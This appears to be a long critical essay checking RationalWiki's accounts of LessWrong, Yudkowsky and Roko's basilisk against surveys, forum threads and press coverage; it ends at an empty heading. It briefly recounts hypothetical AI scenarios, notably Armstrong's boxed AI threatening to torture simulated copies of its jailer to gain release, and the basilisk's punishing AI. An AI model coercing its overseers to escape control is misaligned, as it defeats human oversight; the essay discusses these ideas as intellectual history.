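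According to RationalWiki's editors, the most popular post in LessWrong's history was Karnofsky's critique of its founder's institute. Oddly, they cite it to illustrate how useful the forum was for the institute's recruitment and fundraising, even though the essay advised people not to donate. A LessWrong user called the essay "excellent" in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, the first of a series of threads meant to give each objection proper attention. Members of a cult don't usually respond to criticism this way, and the editors acknowledge that people on the site do change their minds in response to good arguments.

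Later, more serious accusations concerned smaller groups. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reported that the community as a whole was "remarkably functional" but that some groups within it had become "wildly dysfunctional". Its author, a member of the community who acknowledged being close to the subject, interviewed people from several of these groups. The finding gives some support to worries about the culture around LessWrong, but RationalWiki's editors had made a different accusation, that the forum deferred to one man.

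### Academic philosophy and doctorates

The 2021 copy accuses LessWrong's users of "a proud contempt of mainstream and ancient philosophy". It cites a post titled "Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, Not Plato and Kant". (Judea Pearl is a computer scientist known for his work on causation.) *Eliezer Yudkowsky* adds that Yudkowsky considers philosophy easy enough to "re-invent it on the fly". Both are fair evidence of disdain. The 2021 copy also cites a post that compares the site's ideas with those of the philosopher W. V. Quine, so at least some users were reading academic philosophy and looking for common ground.

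Some philosophers have viewed the rationalist movement favorably. In *Advice to a young demon concerning the Rationalist movement*, Henry Shevlin describes himself as an academic philosopher who admires the movement and even identifies with it, though he is aware of its "less constructive aspects". Alexander responded to the wider charge of contempt for academia by pointing out that about 20% of the people over 30 in the latest community survey had PhDs. But people with doctorates can still look down on other departments, and Alexander conceded that the early days of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong "had a lot of this".

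RationalWiki's editors weaken a reasonable case by misreading a passage they quote. They write that Yudkowsky thinks most people with PhDs are "pretty ordinary" compared with the people he spends time with. But the passage is about researchers at conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field then on the margins of AI. Yudkowsky found them ordinary beside John McCarthy and Peter Norvig, two of the most eminent figures in mainstream AI, so he was ranking the academic establishment above the fringe. The editors also say he believes a doctorate in AI is a net negative for his kind of work. In their footnote, he is only "tempted to say" so, and he goes on to joke about forgiving people their reckless youth.

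### Neoreactionaries

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic online movement associated with the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. The editors connect it to LessWrong's custom of avoiding party politics, which Yudkowsky had justified with the slogan "politics is the mind-killer". In their view, the custom let Silicon Valley libertarianism pass for neutrality and left neoreactionaries unchecked. They write that the movement "largely incubated" on LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, and that "cringe-inducing discussions of the merits of racism" encouraged it. They cite the comments on a November 2012 thread of quotations as evidence of those discussions.

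Users did discuss neoreactionary ideas on the forum. In the thread about RationalWiki that LordSnow started in May 2012, one user brought up Yarvin's theory that American liberalism descends from Puritanism, and others upvoted the explanation. Gerard objected that life was too short to read Moldbug, but then looked at one of the essays and explained why its argument failed. Even tracingwoodgrains, who thinks Gerard invented most of the association, accepts that a few users occasionally raised race and IQ. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of tracingwoodgrains's history, *Reliable Sources*, objected that it understated the link.

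The word "incubated" goes further than this evidence, which shows that LessWrong tolerated neoreactionaries. Yarvin started his own blog in 2007, two years before LessWrong existed. LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* lists public rejections of neoreaction by Yudkowsky and Alexander, the site's best-known writers, including a long rebuttal that Alexander published in October 2013. The community's politics are also less libertarian than its reputation. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* cites a 2024 survey of readers of Alexander's blog in which about 20% called themselves libertarian, 35% liberal and 30% social democratic. The survey came a decade after the period in question, and *Rat Traps* still argues that members who take ideas like neoreaction seriously make the community harder to endorse.

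### Few papers

Most of RationalWiki's criticism of the Singularity Institute is in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which notes that Yudkowsky never finished high school and published almost nothing outside his own foundation and blogs. *LessWrong* adds that the institute published no peer-reviewed journal articles until 2012, and then only three, in two journals about consciousness. Karnofsky had also found the institute's output low for the number of staff. He saw no qualifications or achievements that suited its staff to the task, and thought they were spending too much time on LessWrong posts and rationality training.

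So it is odd that the editors add weaker evidence. They count only two citations of Yudkowsky's papers on JSTOR as of 2015, but JSTOR archives journals, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, and computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. They also claim that the institute produced fewer papers in fifteen years than one physics student does while earning a doctorate, but they give no count for either. Elsewhere on the same page, they describe a stream of papers by new staff and several written jointly with Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The comparison might still hold if it included only peer-reviewed papers in good journals.

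### GiveWell and the argument from tiny probabilities

The most authoritative source the editors cite is GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors after studying how much good they do. In a blog post about the institute's annual conference, GiveWell (2010) said that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, but promised to learn more and to change its view if the evidence warranted it. Karnofsky explained the reasons for not recommending the institute in a long essay in 2012. He stressed that GiveWell stood behind the decision, but that the specific arguments were his alone.

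Karnofsky's main objections concerned the institute's plan to work out a theory of "Friendliness", which would ensure that a very powerful AI had goals compatible with human ones. Even if the institute built such a machine and a hundred of the world's most qualified people checked the proof of its safety, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

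He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, the tool. A tool works out which action would best serve a goal but only displays the answer, as Google Maps does with a route, and leaves the decision to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. Since nearly all software already worked like a tool, he saw the institute as encouraging a more dangerous approach than the usual one. Finally, he thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant to the AI that people actually built.

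He also criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements, avoiding tests of its own competence, and losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

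The summary in *LessWrong* reproduces most of the organisational criticisms accurately but omits the objections to the plan. It also criticises the institute for an argument the institute's leaders rejected. The editors write that the institute's case rests on "huge consequences of small probabilities" and link to an article on Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. If a donation had one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of saving 10<sup>30</sup> lives, multiplying the two would value it at ten billion lives, far more than any ordinary charity could offer. Anyone who names a large enough number could exploit a donor who reasons this way.

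Karnofsky had heard this argument from the institute's supporters and rejected it. He noted that the institute's most prominent representatives also rejected it and believed people should give only if they thought the organisation and its arguments were strong. He later added, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), that the term "Pascal's Mugging" had come from the institute. RationalWiki's editors had evidence for this on their own site, since one of the two JSTOR citations of Yudkowsky that they acknowledge is in Bostrom's 2009 article "Pascal's mugging".

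The editors then say GiveWell concluded that donations would work against the institute's goals, "approximately the worst thing you could say about a charity". Karnofsky did write that withholding money was probably better for the institute's mission than giving it. But in the same passage he declined to take that view to its extreme, and said the case for the institute having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did. He also praised the staff's sincerity and the new leadership, and called reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising cause for donors.

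By early 2015 he had changed his mind about the risk from AI. In 2012 he had assumed that some experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that many were uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious. He had expected researchers to ignore or ridicule Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, but it won a good deal of support, and none of the critics he read used his distinction between tools and agents. He also thought that the institute, by then called MIRI, had dealt with some of his complaints about how it was run.

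Progress in machine learning also influenced Karnofsky. RationalWiki's editors criticize Yudkowsky for expecting AI to come from abstract decision theory, when real research "is based on learning". They were right about the research, but Karnofsky thought learning systems made the institute's worry more serious, because people cannot easily see how such systems reach their answers and because training an agent might be easier than building a tool. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he helped run, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

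The 2021 copy mentions his change of mind in half a sentence in brackets. The other half claims that effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, now like LessWrong because they have been "driving the remaining sensible people out".

### Quotations, passives and jokes

The editors often state a favourable fact and attach an insult to it. They recommend Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem as interesting and well written, and add that readers shouldn't think otherwise "just because" he wants to live forever as a computer simulation. They credit him with finishing his Harry Potter novel, unlike most fan fiction writers. These concessions are real, and a reader could learn from the article that LessWrong's users give unusually generously to charity. The concessions also make the page seem fair-minded, which lends credibility to its unsourced parts.

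The passive voice also lets RationalWiki report opinions without attributing them. "The site has been accused of being a personality cult" doesn't say who made the accusation, so a reader can't judge whether that person was well informed or even existed. RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* says that on LessWrong he is "viewed as the smartest two-legged being to ever walk this planet". It doesn't say who views him this way, and the same page records that Yudkowsky himself has allowed that the mathematician John Conway may be smarter.

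RationalWiki made some of its criticism through the quotations it placed at the head of the page and its sections. *LessWrong* opens with a quotation from the writer Andrew Hickey, who at first found the forum's users interesting, was put off by a racist and by self-described pick-up artists, and ended up wanting the place "burned down". This is one former reader's honest reaction, and the editors don't balance it with one from somebody who stayed. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the section on his fiction begins with Alexander lamenting that the future of the species is "in the hands of a guy who writes crossover fan-fiction". Alexander, already a regular on LessWrong, was making a friendly joke in a 2009 comment on one of Yudkowsky's comic stories, but without that context the quotation reads as a serious expression of alarm.

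RationalWiki's jokes are the hardest part of its portrayal to answer. *Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls its subject's body a "meat suit" in a caption and describes him as probably vulnerable to hemlock, the poison that killed Socrates. Neither joke makes a claim that anyone could check, but together they imply, before any argument begins, that Yudkowsky thinks he is a great philosopher and expects to become software. His own writing gives some support to the first idea, and the second exaggerates his hopes for life extension.

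## RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, checked claim by claim

RationalWiki's editors first wrote about the basilisk in their article on LessWrong. A few months after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, an anonymous editor added that there was apparently an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it for everyone's sanity, and commented, "Yes they really do believe that."

The separate article came later. In the March 2021 copy of *Roko's basilisk*, the editors say that theirs was about the only site discussing the subject, so distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help with an idea they couldn't discuss there. The editors wrote the article in response. They don't say how many people emailed, and nobody else can check the emails. But they addressed a long part of the article to frightened readers, which would be odd if they only wanted to ridicule LessWrong.

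David Gerard, who seems to have been the article's most devoted editor, was working on it by early 2013 and returned to it hundreds of times over the following years. Soon after the deletion, he had called the affair "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong". The editors write that the story "soon" spread beyond the forum because of the Streisand effect, but the Google Trends page they cite shows searches for "Roko's basilisk" rising in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion. Some people may have searched under other names, since nobody used this one until 2011, but the delay suggests that few outsiders were curious at first.

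### The copy of the deleted post

RationalWiki also hosted a copy of Roko's post and its comments. LessWrong's moderators had removed the original, so anyone who wanted to quote or check it needed a copy. When LessWrong's contributors published their own wiki page about the affair in October 2015, they linked to RationalWiki's copy. A reader reported that the link was broken and recommended a copy on another site that showed more clearly which comments replied to which.

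Scholars and bloggers used the wiki too. Singler's bibliography in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* includes RationalWiki's article on LessWrong as well as LessWrong's own page on the basilisk. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) recommends RationalWiki as "the definitive source on the subject" and admits to having little to add. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread from November 2014, one user noticed that RationalWiki's page was firmly at the top of Google's results and suggested a page explaining what LessWrong's users thought of the idea, but the ban lasted another eleven months.

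By 2016 nearly as many people in LessWrong's own circle had read the argument on RationalWiki as in Roko's post. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports 3,083 respondents to that year's community survey, which ran from 24 March to 1 May. "Diaspora" refers to the blogs and other sites to which many of LessWrong's users had moved. Asked where they had read the argument, 323 people chose Roko's post, 314 RationalWiki, 234 LessWrong's wiki and only 71 a news article. Many of the 323 must have read a copy, because the original was online for less than four hours.

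The editors kept the post, so readers can check the article against its main source. They also supplied 96 footnotes, which make several of the article's mistakes easy to find.

### Jokes, explanations and advice

The article begins with quotations mocking the basilisk, a summary, and an account of Yudkowsky's reaction. The editors then explain the ideas behind the argument one at a time, from friendly AI to trade between parties who never communicate. Next they cover Roko's posts, the ban and its aftermath, and the resemblance to Pascal's wager. At the end they list the basilisk's appearances in novels, comics, games and television programmes.

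The explanations are more careful than the jokes suggest. The editors point out that the AI in Roko's scenario is supposed to be good, not malicious, and that the threat means nothing to someone who doesn't regard a simulated copy as themselves. But they also say that much of the article will make more sense if readers replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". That substitution makes the subject easier to laugh at but doesn't help explain it, because acausal trade involves predicting how another agent works, and people who pray don't usually think they are doing that with God.

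Some of the article's retelling is loose. It says that partners' threats to leave over money had been a problem for "some" of the institute's donors. The footnote quotes Roko as writing that one unnamed person's partner had pressed that person to be less involved in the movement. The editors admit there that the quotation doesn't mention money, but defend their reading on the grounds that the rest of the post is about giving. Their reading is a guess, and a reader who skips the footnotes will take it for a fact about several couples.

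The longest part of the article is advice headed "So you're worrying about the Basilisk". The editors say they wrote it from within LessWrong's way of thinking, to help people who already accept some of its ideas. They list about a dozen conditions that must all be true for the threat to work, including that a human can usefully model a superintelligence, that this particular AI will exist, that it can reconstruct a dead person accurately, and that it has no better use for its resources than torture. A chain of assumptions quickly becomes improbable. If there were twelve independent conditions, each with an even chance of being true, the chance of all of them being true would be 1 in 4,096. The real conditions aren't independent, and most deserve much less than even odds.

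The editors overstate this point when they conclude that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is. Adding details can make a story more vivid but less probable, yet a story can also be convincing because there is good evidence for it. They make a stronger point when they remind readers that a decision theory isn't binding on anybody, since a person whose theory gives terrible results can stop using it. They also repeat an objection from the novelist Charles Stross, who noted that if an AI develops by repeatedly improving itself, people alive today will have had only a remote part in creating it. Stross compared blaming them for the delay to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendant.

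Finally, the editors advise readers to spend time with people outside LessWrong, talk to them about other things, and see a therapist if the anxiety continues even though they know it is unreasonable. They also recommend a guide by XiXiDu, the LessWrong user who had called the wiki's article about the forum "awful" in 2010, and invite anyone who needs more help to write on the discussion page.

LessWrong's moderators eventually gave much the same advice. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon (2023) tells worried newcomers that such threats don't work on humans and that they should treat the anxiety like any other, by talking to friends or a therapist or by going outside. Raemon was less sure that argument would help, because worried people would read a rebuttal and come back with a special case it hadn't covered, and no explanation seemed to satisfy them. If Raemon is right,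 RationalWiki's practical advice probably helped people more than its dozen conditions did, though Raemon admits not knowing what works.

### Was it an argument for giving money?

Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, quoted the article's opening as it then stood in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). The editors introduced the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager and as "an argument used" to win people over to singularitarian beliefs, or even to get money out of them. Bensinger objected to the words "an argument used" because the editors didn't say who had used it, and he had never seen them cite an example. He suspected that other sites had then picked up the claim from RationalWiki.

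Bensinger also thought the editors had Roko's purpose backwards. Roko had proposed replacing CEV, so Bensinger read the post as an argument against building such an AI, not for funding it.

Bensinger traced the mistake to a confusion between asserting "if P then Q" and arguing for Q. Roko asserted that if CEV is the right goal for a powerful AI (P), then such an AI ought to punish donors who hold back (Q). Someone convinced of P could conclude that Q is true and start giving more. Someone who finds Q monstrous could use the same conditional to conclude that P is false and CEV needs replacing. A reader could also accept the conditional while undecided about both claims.

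Roko did, however, suggest the lottery scheme as a way to satisfy the threat for a dollar or two, so Bensinger oversimplified when he said that "the opposite is true". But neither the scheme nor the proposal to replace CEV is an appeal for money, and an institute that hoped to profit from the threat would have had little reason to welcome a way to satisfy it so cheaply.

Bensinger thought the difference mattered because accusing somebody of using a bad argument to extort money is far more serious than saying that somebody once posted a bad argument on his blog. By 2021 the editors had softened the opening and no longer wrote that anybody used the argument, only that it resembles Pascal's wager in suggesting that people should accept singularitarian ideas "or financially support their development". Much further down, they state that Roko wrote partly to point out a possible flaw in CEV, and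 they quote the comment about replacing it. Someone who read only the introduction would still misunderstand what Roko wanted.

The editors did have evidence of extravagant fundraising. They cite a talk in which a speaker for the Singularity Institute estimated that $100 of funding would save about 800 lives, or eight per dollar. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, said critics had taken the figure out of context. Anna Salamon, another of its leaders, said in 2014 that her estimate had come down since 2009 but was still high. The speaker told donors that they would save other people and didn't threaten the donors themselves. The editors also quote a programmer who was giving the institute as much as possible, but that comment dates from April 2010, three months before Roko's post.

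The 2016 survey is a weak test of whether fear of the basilisk led to donations. Respondents who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given to MIRI. Together they had given about $6,600, or roughly 5% of all the money respondents reported, which was close to their share of respondents. People who already worry about AI are more likely both to donate and to take the basilisk seriously, so the figures don't show that taking it seriously led people to donate. A single invented donation could also distort the totals.

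### Did LessWrong's users believe it?

By the 2021 copy, the article had moved a long way from "Yes they really do believe that." It said that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky considers the basilisk true, but that "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". The first half is an important correction, and it is in the introduction, where readers will see it, but the second half partly undoes it.

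The editors have in mind premises such as that superintelligent AI is coming, that a copy of a person is that person, that every possible outcome happens somewhere, and that people's welfare can be added up as numbers. Yudkowsky did hold views like these, but the editors attribute them to the whole site, mainly by citing his essays. For the last premise, they cite a post in which he asked whether one person should suffer fifty years of torture to spare a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye, and answered that torture was the obvious choice. The post is good evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 2007, but much weaker evidence of what the thousands of people who later registered on his forum believed.

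Accepting almost all of an argument's premises also doesn't mean nearly accepting its conclusion, since one false premise is enough to defeat the argument. Yudkowsky rejected the premises that turn the background ideas into a threat. The article quotes him as saying there is about zero probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it, and it acknowledges his other objections. The sentence about premises is therefore roughly true of the background ideas, but it gives the impression that Yudkowsky was close to accepting the conclusion.

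The article offers little evidence that other people believed the argument. It says that commenters on Roko's post found the reasoning so compelling that they now expected punishment for having read it. It gives no footnote for this, and elsewhere it praises the same comments for their "extensive refutation" of the idea. Both descriptions could be accurate, if a few people panicked while others argued. The article also claims that some users tried to erase traces of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them, but the footnote consists of the word "Really" and a single link. Finally, it cites a 2013 comment by Michael Anissimov, formerly the institute's advocacy director, that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously. That comment is evidence of Anissimov's own opinion, and it implies that he thought most people disagreed.

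The survey's organisers asked whether Roko's argument was correct. Of the 1,469 respondents, 1,055 (72%) said no and 75 (5%) said yes. Eight of those 75 had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was. Another 339 (23%) said the argument was correct but its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons.

Those results support Bensinger's statement that LessWrong's users hadn't generally accepted the argument. The in-between answer also supports a commenter who told him that users had thought the basilisk "plausible instead of ridiculous", so people who mocked them for believing it were mistaken, but not completely. The survey can't settle what users thought in July 2010, since it came almost six years later and many respondents had first read the argument on the site that ridiculed it. But more than a quarter of respondents saw some merit in it, and the proportion seems unlikely to have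 been close to zero when the post was new.

### Did it harm readers?

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2010 notice that the post had caused psychological damage to "at least some readers", and RationalWiki's editors write that some people "spiraled into severe distress". Neither gives a number. Yudkowsky had a reason to stress the harm because it justified deleting the post, and RationalWiki's editors had one because it made LessWrong look absurd to their readers. Roko mentioned a person who had nightmares, but that person had been worrying before the post existed. Roko's own regret, expressed in December 2010, is better evidence, though it covered everything that had led up to the idea and not just the post.

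Raemon is a more useful witness on this point, because someone who helps run LessWrong would presumably prefer that the problem didn't exist. In 2023, thirteen years after the post, the site's moderators were still hearing about once a month from a new user worried about the basilisk or something similar. Other people may have worried without writing about it, and some of those who wrote may have stopped worrying quickly.

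The only broad figures come from the survey, which asked whether people had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. In response, 142 people (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worry about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. The two kinds of yes add up to about one in five. This is less alarming than it may sound, because the question covered any anxiety at any time, including a moment's unease on first hearing the idea.

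The organisers also asked about the longest time that people had spent worrying. The 1,518 answers were as follows:

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

These answers don't fit well with the earlier ones. More than 800 people said how long they had worried, but only 331 had said they ever felt anxious, so hundreds must have counted thinking about the basilisk for a minute as worrying. The 93 people who worried for a day or more are probably closer to what most readers would call distressed. Respondents with an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder were considerably more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, which supports the advice to see a therapist.

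Respondents chose whether to take the survey, and only about half of them answered these questions. People who had found the basilisk upsetting might have been keen to report it, or might have left LessWrong's circle years earlier, and nobody can tell which effect was larger. *Roko's basilisk* rightly warns that the sample was self-selected, but then says the result shows "non-negligible ongoing concern". The result can't show that, because the question was whether someone had *ever* been anxious. A separate question covered current worry, but the article leaves it out. Only 29 people (1.8%) said they were worried about the basilisk at the time, and another 60 (3.7%) said they were but that they worry about everything.

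The basilisk frightened some people, a few of them badly and for a long time. The evidence doesn't show how many needed treatment, or how many would have been just as anxious about something else.

### Did the ban hide the rebuttals?

The editors' most sympathetic complaint is that the ban hurt the people it was meant to protect, because moderators removed the rebuttals along with the basilisk. The preserved thread supports this, since it contains several of the main objections, including Yudkowsky's own.

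Bensinger, writing from LessWrong's side, conceded much of this. He wrote that the ban had left LessWrong's users little opportunity to explain their views or correct misconceptions, and he put a big part of the blame for the resulting "mythology" on the site's moderation. The points on which both sides agree are probably true, since they embarrass LessWrong.

The rebuttals were hidden only on LessWrong, however. By early 2013 a worried reader could find some on RationalWiki and in the thread Yudkowsky had opened on Reddit. The editors complain that in that thread he kept calling people's arguments flawed without saying why. He explained himself at greater length in 2014, but said he was still withholding some objections in case the ones he had given proved flawed, so he did not offer complete reassurance. Readers who trusted LessWrong more than its critics had to seek help from a site that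 was making fun of them.

In the comments on Bensinger's post, two users argued over whether secrecy could be justified at all. One compared banning discussion to hiding a program's code from outside reviewers, which tends to leave more mistakes in it. The other replied that discussing a dangerous idea in public was like running untested code on a critical system. The second comparison works only if reading the idea is itself harmful, which was the point in dispute. Even if reading it was harmful, moderators could have left up a short notice explaining why such threats don't work without repeating the details, roughly as Raemon's post does.

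| Claim by RationalWiki's editors | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The basilisk was an argument for giving money | Misleading. Roko wanted a different design for the AI, but also told donors how to avoid punishment cheaply. The editors cite nobody who used the argument to raise money. |
| LessWrong's users believed it (about 2010) | Unsupported as a general claim, and the editors later withdrew it. In 2016, 5% of respondents called the argument correct and 23% said so with reservations. |
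| LessWrong accepts almost all of the premises (2021) | Partly true of Yudkowsky, who rejected the premises that create the threat. Poorly supported for other users. |
| Some readers suffered severe distress | True of a small number of people. Nobody knows how many. |
| The survey shows "ongoing concern" | Wrong question cited. About 5.5% of respondents said they were worried at the time, most of them people who worry about everything. |
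| The ban hid the rebuttals | True on LessWrong until 2015. Readers could find rebuttals elsewhere by early 2013. |

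## How the story reached the press, and what came from RationalWiki

Journalists, bloggers and scholars retold the basilisk story many times between 2012 and 2021, always after RationalWiki's editors had first mentioned it. The timing is weak evidence that they used RationalWiki, because a writer could also have read a surviving copy of Roko's post, talked to LessWrong's users or borrowed from another journalist. A citation or link, wording copied from the wiki, a mistake that only its editors made, or a statement by the writer or an informant would be better evidence.

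A citation, an admission or a passage copied word for word shows that an article drew on RationalWiki. Scattered similarities to the wiki's phrasing or errors make this probable. Timing and a similar tone alone don't support the claim, though it may still be true.

A resemblance between a press story and RationalWiki's article doesn't by itself show that the journalist drew on the wiki. RationalWiki's volunteers kept rewriting the article, and they also read and quoted the press, so a phrase that appears in both a 2014 magazine and the March 2021 copy of *Roko's basilisk* could have originated in either. Almost everyone who hears the argument thinks of hell or Pascal's wager, so a journalist could have made either comparison without reading RationalWiki.

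### Press and blogs before 2014

The earliest press article on the basilisk that RationalWiki cites is Nitasha Tiku's "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", about New York's futurists. Betabeat, the *New York Observer*'s technology site, published it on 25 July 2012. RationalWiki cites it as an example of journalists using the basilisk as a "reliable space-filler", and of LessWrong users still being reluctant to speak of it aloud.

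LessWrong's users discussed Tiku's article in the thread *article about lw faith hope and singularity*. Several dismissed it as tabloid gossip, while one was impressed that "almost nothing in the piece is false". They also argued over whether to link to it, and the user who started the thread eventually added a link, marked so that search engines would not count it. The surviving comments are mostly about the community's image and don't mention the basilisk, but they are a poor guide to what people wrote at the time. RationalWiki's editors point to a LessWrong post about the news coverage, probably this one, where moderators had deleted a run of comments.

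According to commenters, Tiku had talked to members of the New York group at a party, so she could have heard about the basilisk from them. No evidence links her article to RationalWiki, which may not yet have had a separate page on the basilisk.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross criticised the basilisk on his blog on 23 February 2013. The documented borrowing went from Stross to RationalWiki, whose editors took his comparison with Hitler's great-great-grandmother from that post. They also put a joke sent to Stross on Twitter the day before his post at the top of their article. It likened the basilisk to The Game, which people lose by thinking about it.

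### RationalWiki's text on MetaFilter

On 15 June 2014 a member of MetaFilter, a site where people share and discuss links, started the thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). Most of the opening post consists of three sentences from RationalWiki's article, two of which were still in the 2021 copy of the article almost word for word.

The member shortened the first sentence, which is about people who suffered serious distress after thinking about the basilisk, and marked the cut with an ellipsis. At that point, the 2021 copy has the words "even when they're fairly sure intellectually that it's a silly problem". If the 2014 version also had those words, MetaFilter's readers learned that the idea had upset people but not that the same people had doubted it. The second sentence was the poorly supported claim that some users were trying to erase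 traces of themselves.

In the third sentence, the editors wrote that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk wouldn't work but wouldn't explain why. By 2021 they had rewritten that sentence and added reasons he had since given on Reddit. Further down the page, they still complained that he had refused to give arguments. The MetaFilter post kept its copy of the older version, so anyone who found it later would have read the complaint without his reasons.

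The replies give some idea of how strangers took this introduction. One commenter had assumed that LessWrong was "a pretty low-key forum for discussing cognitive biases" and said they could not have imagined this. Another wrote that LessWrong's users talked about rationality but in fact worshipped their leaders and scriptures, and 61 people marked that comment as a favourite. Seven people favourited a comment by a member who objected that the affair showed the community at its worst, and that nobody would judge MetaFilter by its ugliest argument.

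Commenters also refuted the basilisk quickly. One pointed out within 24 minutes that a different AI might just as well punish the people who *had* helped to create it. Within an hour, another imagined telling a blackmailing AI that it should have foreseen his refusal. These were two of the main objections that Yudkowsky had deleted from LessWrong along with Roko's post.

Some members followed the link and criticised what they found. One complained that "the wiki" never made clear which theory of personal identity the argument needed, and laughed at the editors' remark that the idea of running a person's mind on another computer "is not controversial". The editors later changed this to "not unduly strange", so they were still improving the text after people had begun to copy it.

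### Auerbach's article in Slate

A month later, on 17 July 2014, the online magazine *Slate* published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" by David Auerbach, a technology columnist. Auerbach introduced the basilisk as an internet legend like Slender Man, in which an evil and godlike AI tortures anyone who thinks about it too hard. He wrote that "some very influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe it". He named Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil as backers of MIRI but didn't name anyone who believed in the basilisk.

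Further down, Auerbach narrowed the believers to "at least some of the LessWrong members". Bensinger later objected that Auerbach had glossed over how many users, if any, accepted the argument, and had repeated a friend's suggestion that belief in it might be a "referendum on autism". The objection is fair, because Auerbach quoted Yudkowsky and Roko only from their online writing and gave no sign of having asked anyone on LessWrong what they thought.

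Auerbach explained the threat through Newcomb's problem. In his version, the AI offers two boxes and wants the player to take both, which means devoting one's life to creating the AI. A player who takes only the second box finds eternal torment inside. Auerbach added that the choice mattered now because the reader might already be living in a simulation run by the AI.

Auerbach probably used RationalWiki, but this is not documented. The wiki's editors include his article in their list of press pieces that have quoted or cited it. He never mentions RationalWiki by name, so the citation would have to be a link. He also quotes Roko's wish never to have come across "the tools to inflict such large amounts of potential self-harm". Roko wrote this in December 2010 under a different username, in a LessWrong thread about careers in research. Auerbach is unlikely to have found it there on his own,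 and RationalWiki's editors quote the passage and link to it. However, they may not have added it until after his article appeared in July 2014.

Auerbach's main mistakes, however, differ from the wiki's. He described Roko's AI as "somewhat malevolent", whereas RationalWiki's editors stress that it is supposed to be benevolent. They had made that point before he wrote, since a MetaFilter commenter mentioned it in June. Auerbach also wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and driven them to the point of breakdown. In both the wiki's account and the original thread, Roko himself mentioned the nightmares, and he described one person who was already having them. Auerbach seems to have combined this with Yudkowsky's notice about psychological damage to "at least some readers".

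The suggestion that the reader might be in a simulation comes from a different argument, which Stuart Armstrong posted on LessWrong in February 2010. In Armstrong's story, an AI locked in a box threatens to torture millions of copies of its jailer, then asks how certain he is that he isn't one of them. RationalWiki's editors noted in 2021 that Roko didn't use this argument. A MetaFilter commenter had also mixed up the two arguments, quoting Armstrong's story as though it were the basilisk "in other words". Apart from this similarity, nothing suggests that Auerbach had read the MetaFilter thread, and the two arguments are easy to confuse.

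Auerbach's *Slate* article also doesn't contain the wiki's most damaging mistake, the claim that somebody had used the basilisk to raise money. He did warn that messianic ambitions, a belief in one's own infallibility and "a lot of cash" never work out well together. But he was complaining about rich people funding Yudkowsky's institute, which they did for reasons other than the basilisk.

Auerbach had also read beyond the wiki's article. He quoted the end of Yudkowsky's comment, about people clever enough to have a dangerous thought but not clever enough to keep quiet. The editors leave that part out of their extract in the 2021 copy. Auerbach could have found the full comment in RationalWiki's copy of the thread or somewhere else. He also reported that Yudkowsky had compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, the book of forbidden knowledge in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The comparison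 that RationalWiki's editors quote comes from a comment Yudkowsky wrote three days after Auerbach's article appeared, so Auerbach must have been referring to an earlier one.

Auerbach explained the ban more carefully than many later writers did. He wrote that Yudkowsky censored the subject because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he thought the AI existed or would exist. Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation on Reddit a few weeks later. Auerbach's explanation came after the opening paragraphs of his article, so readers who stopped there would have been left with the impression of an evil AI and its wealthy believers.

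RationalWiki's editors then cited Auerbach to support their own article. After describing Yudkowsky's choice of torture over dust specks, they quote Auerbach's remark that he worried less about the basilisk than about people who think they have transcended conventional morality. Auerbach had used the same example to make that point. If he found it on RationalWiki, the editors were citing a source that their own wiki had influenced. But Yudkowsky's essay had been online since 2007, so Auerbach may have found it without them.

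### Retellings after Slate

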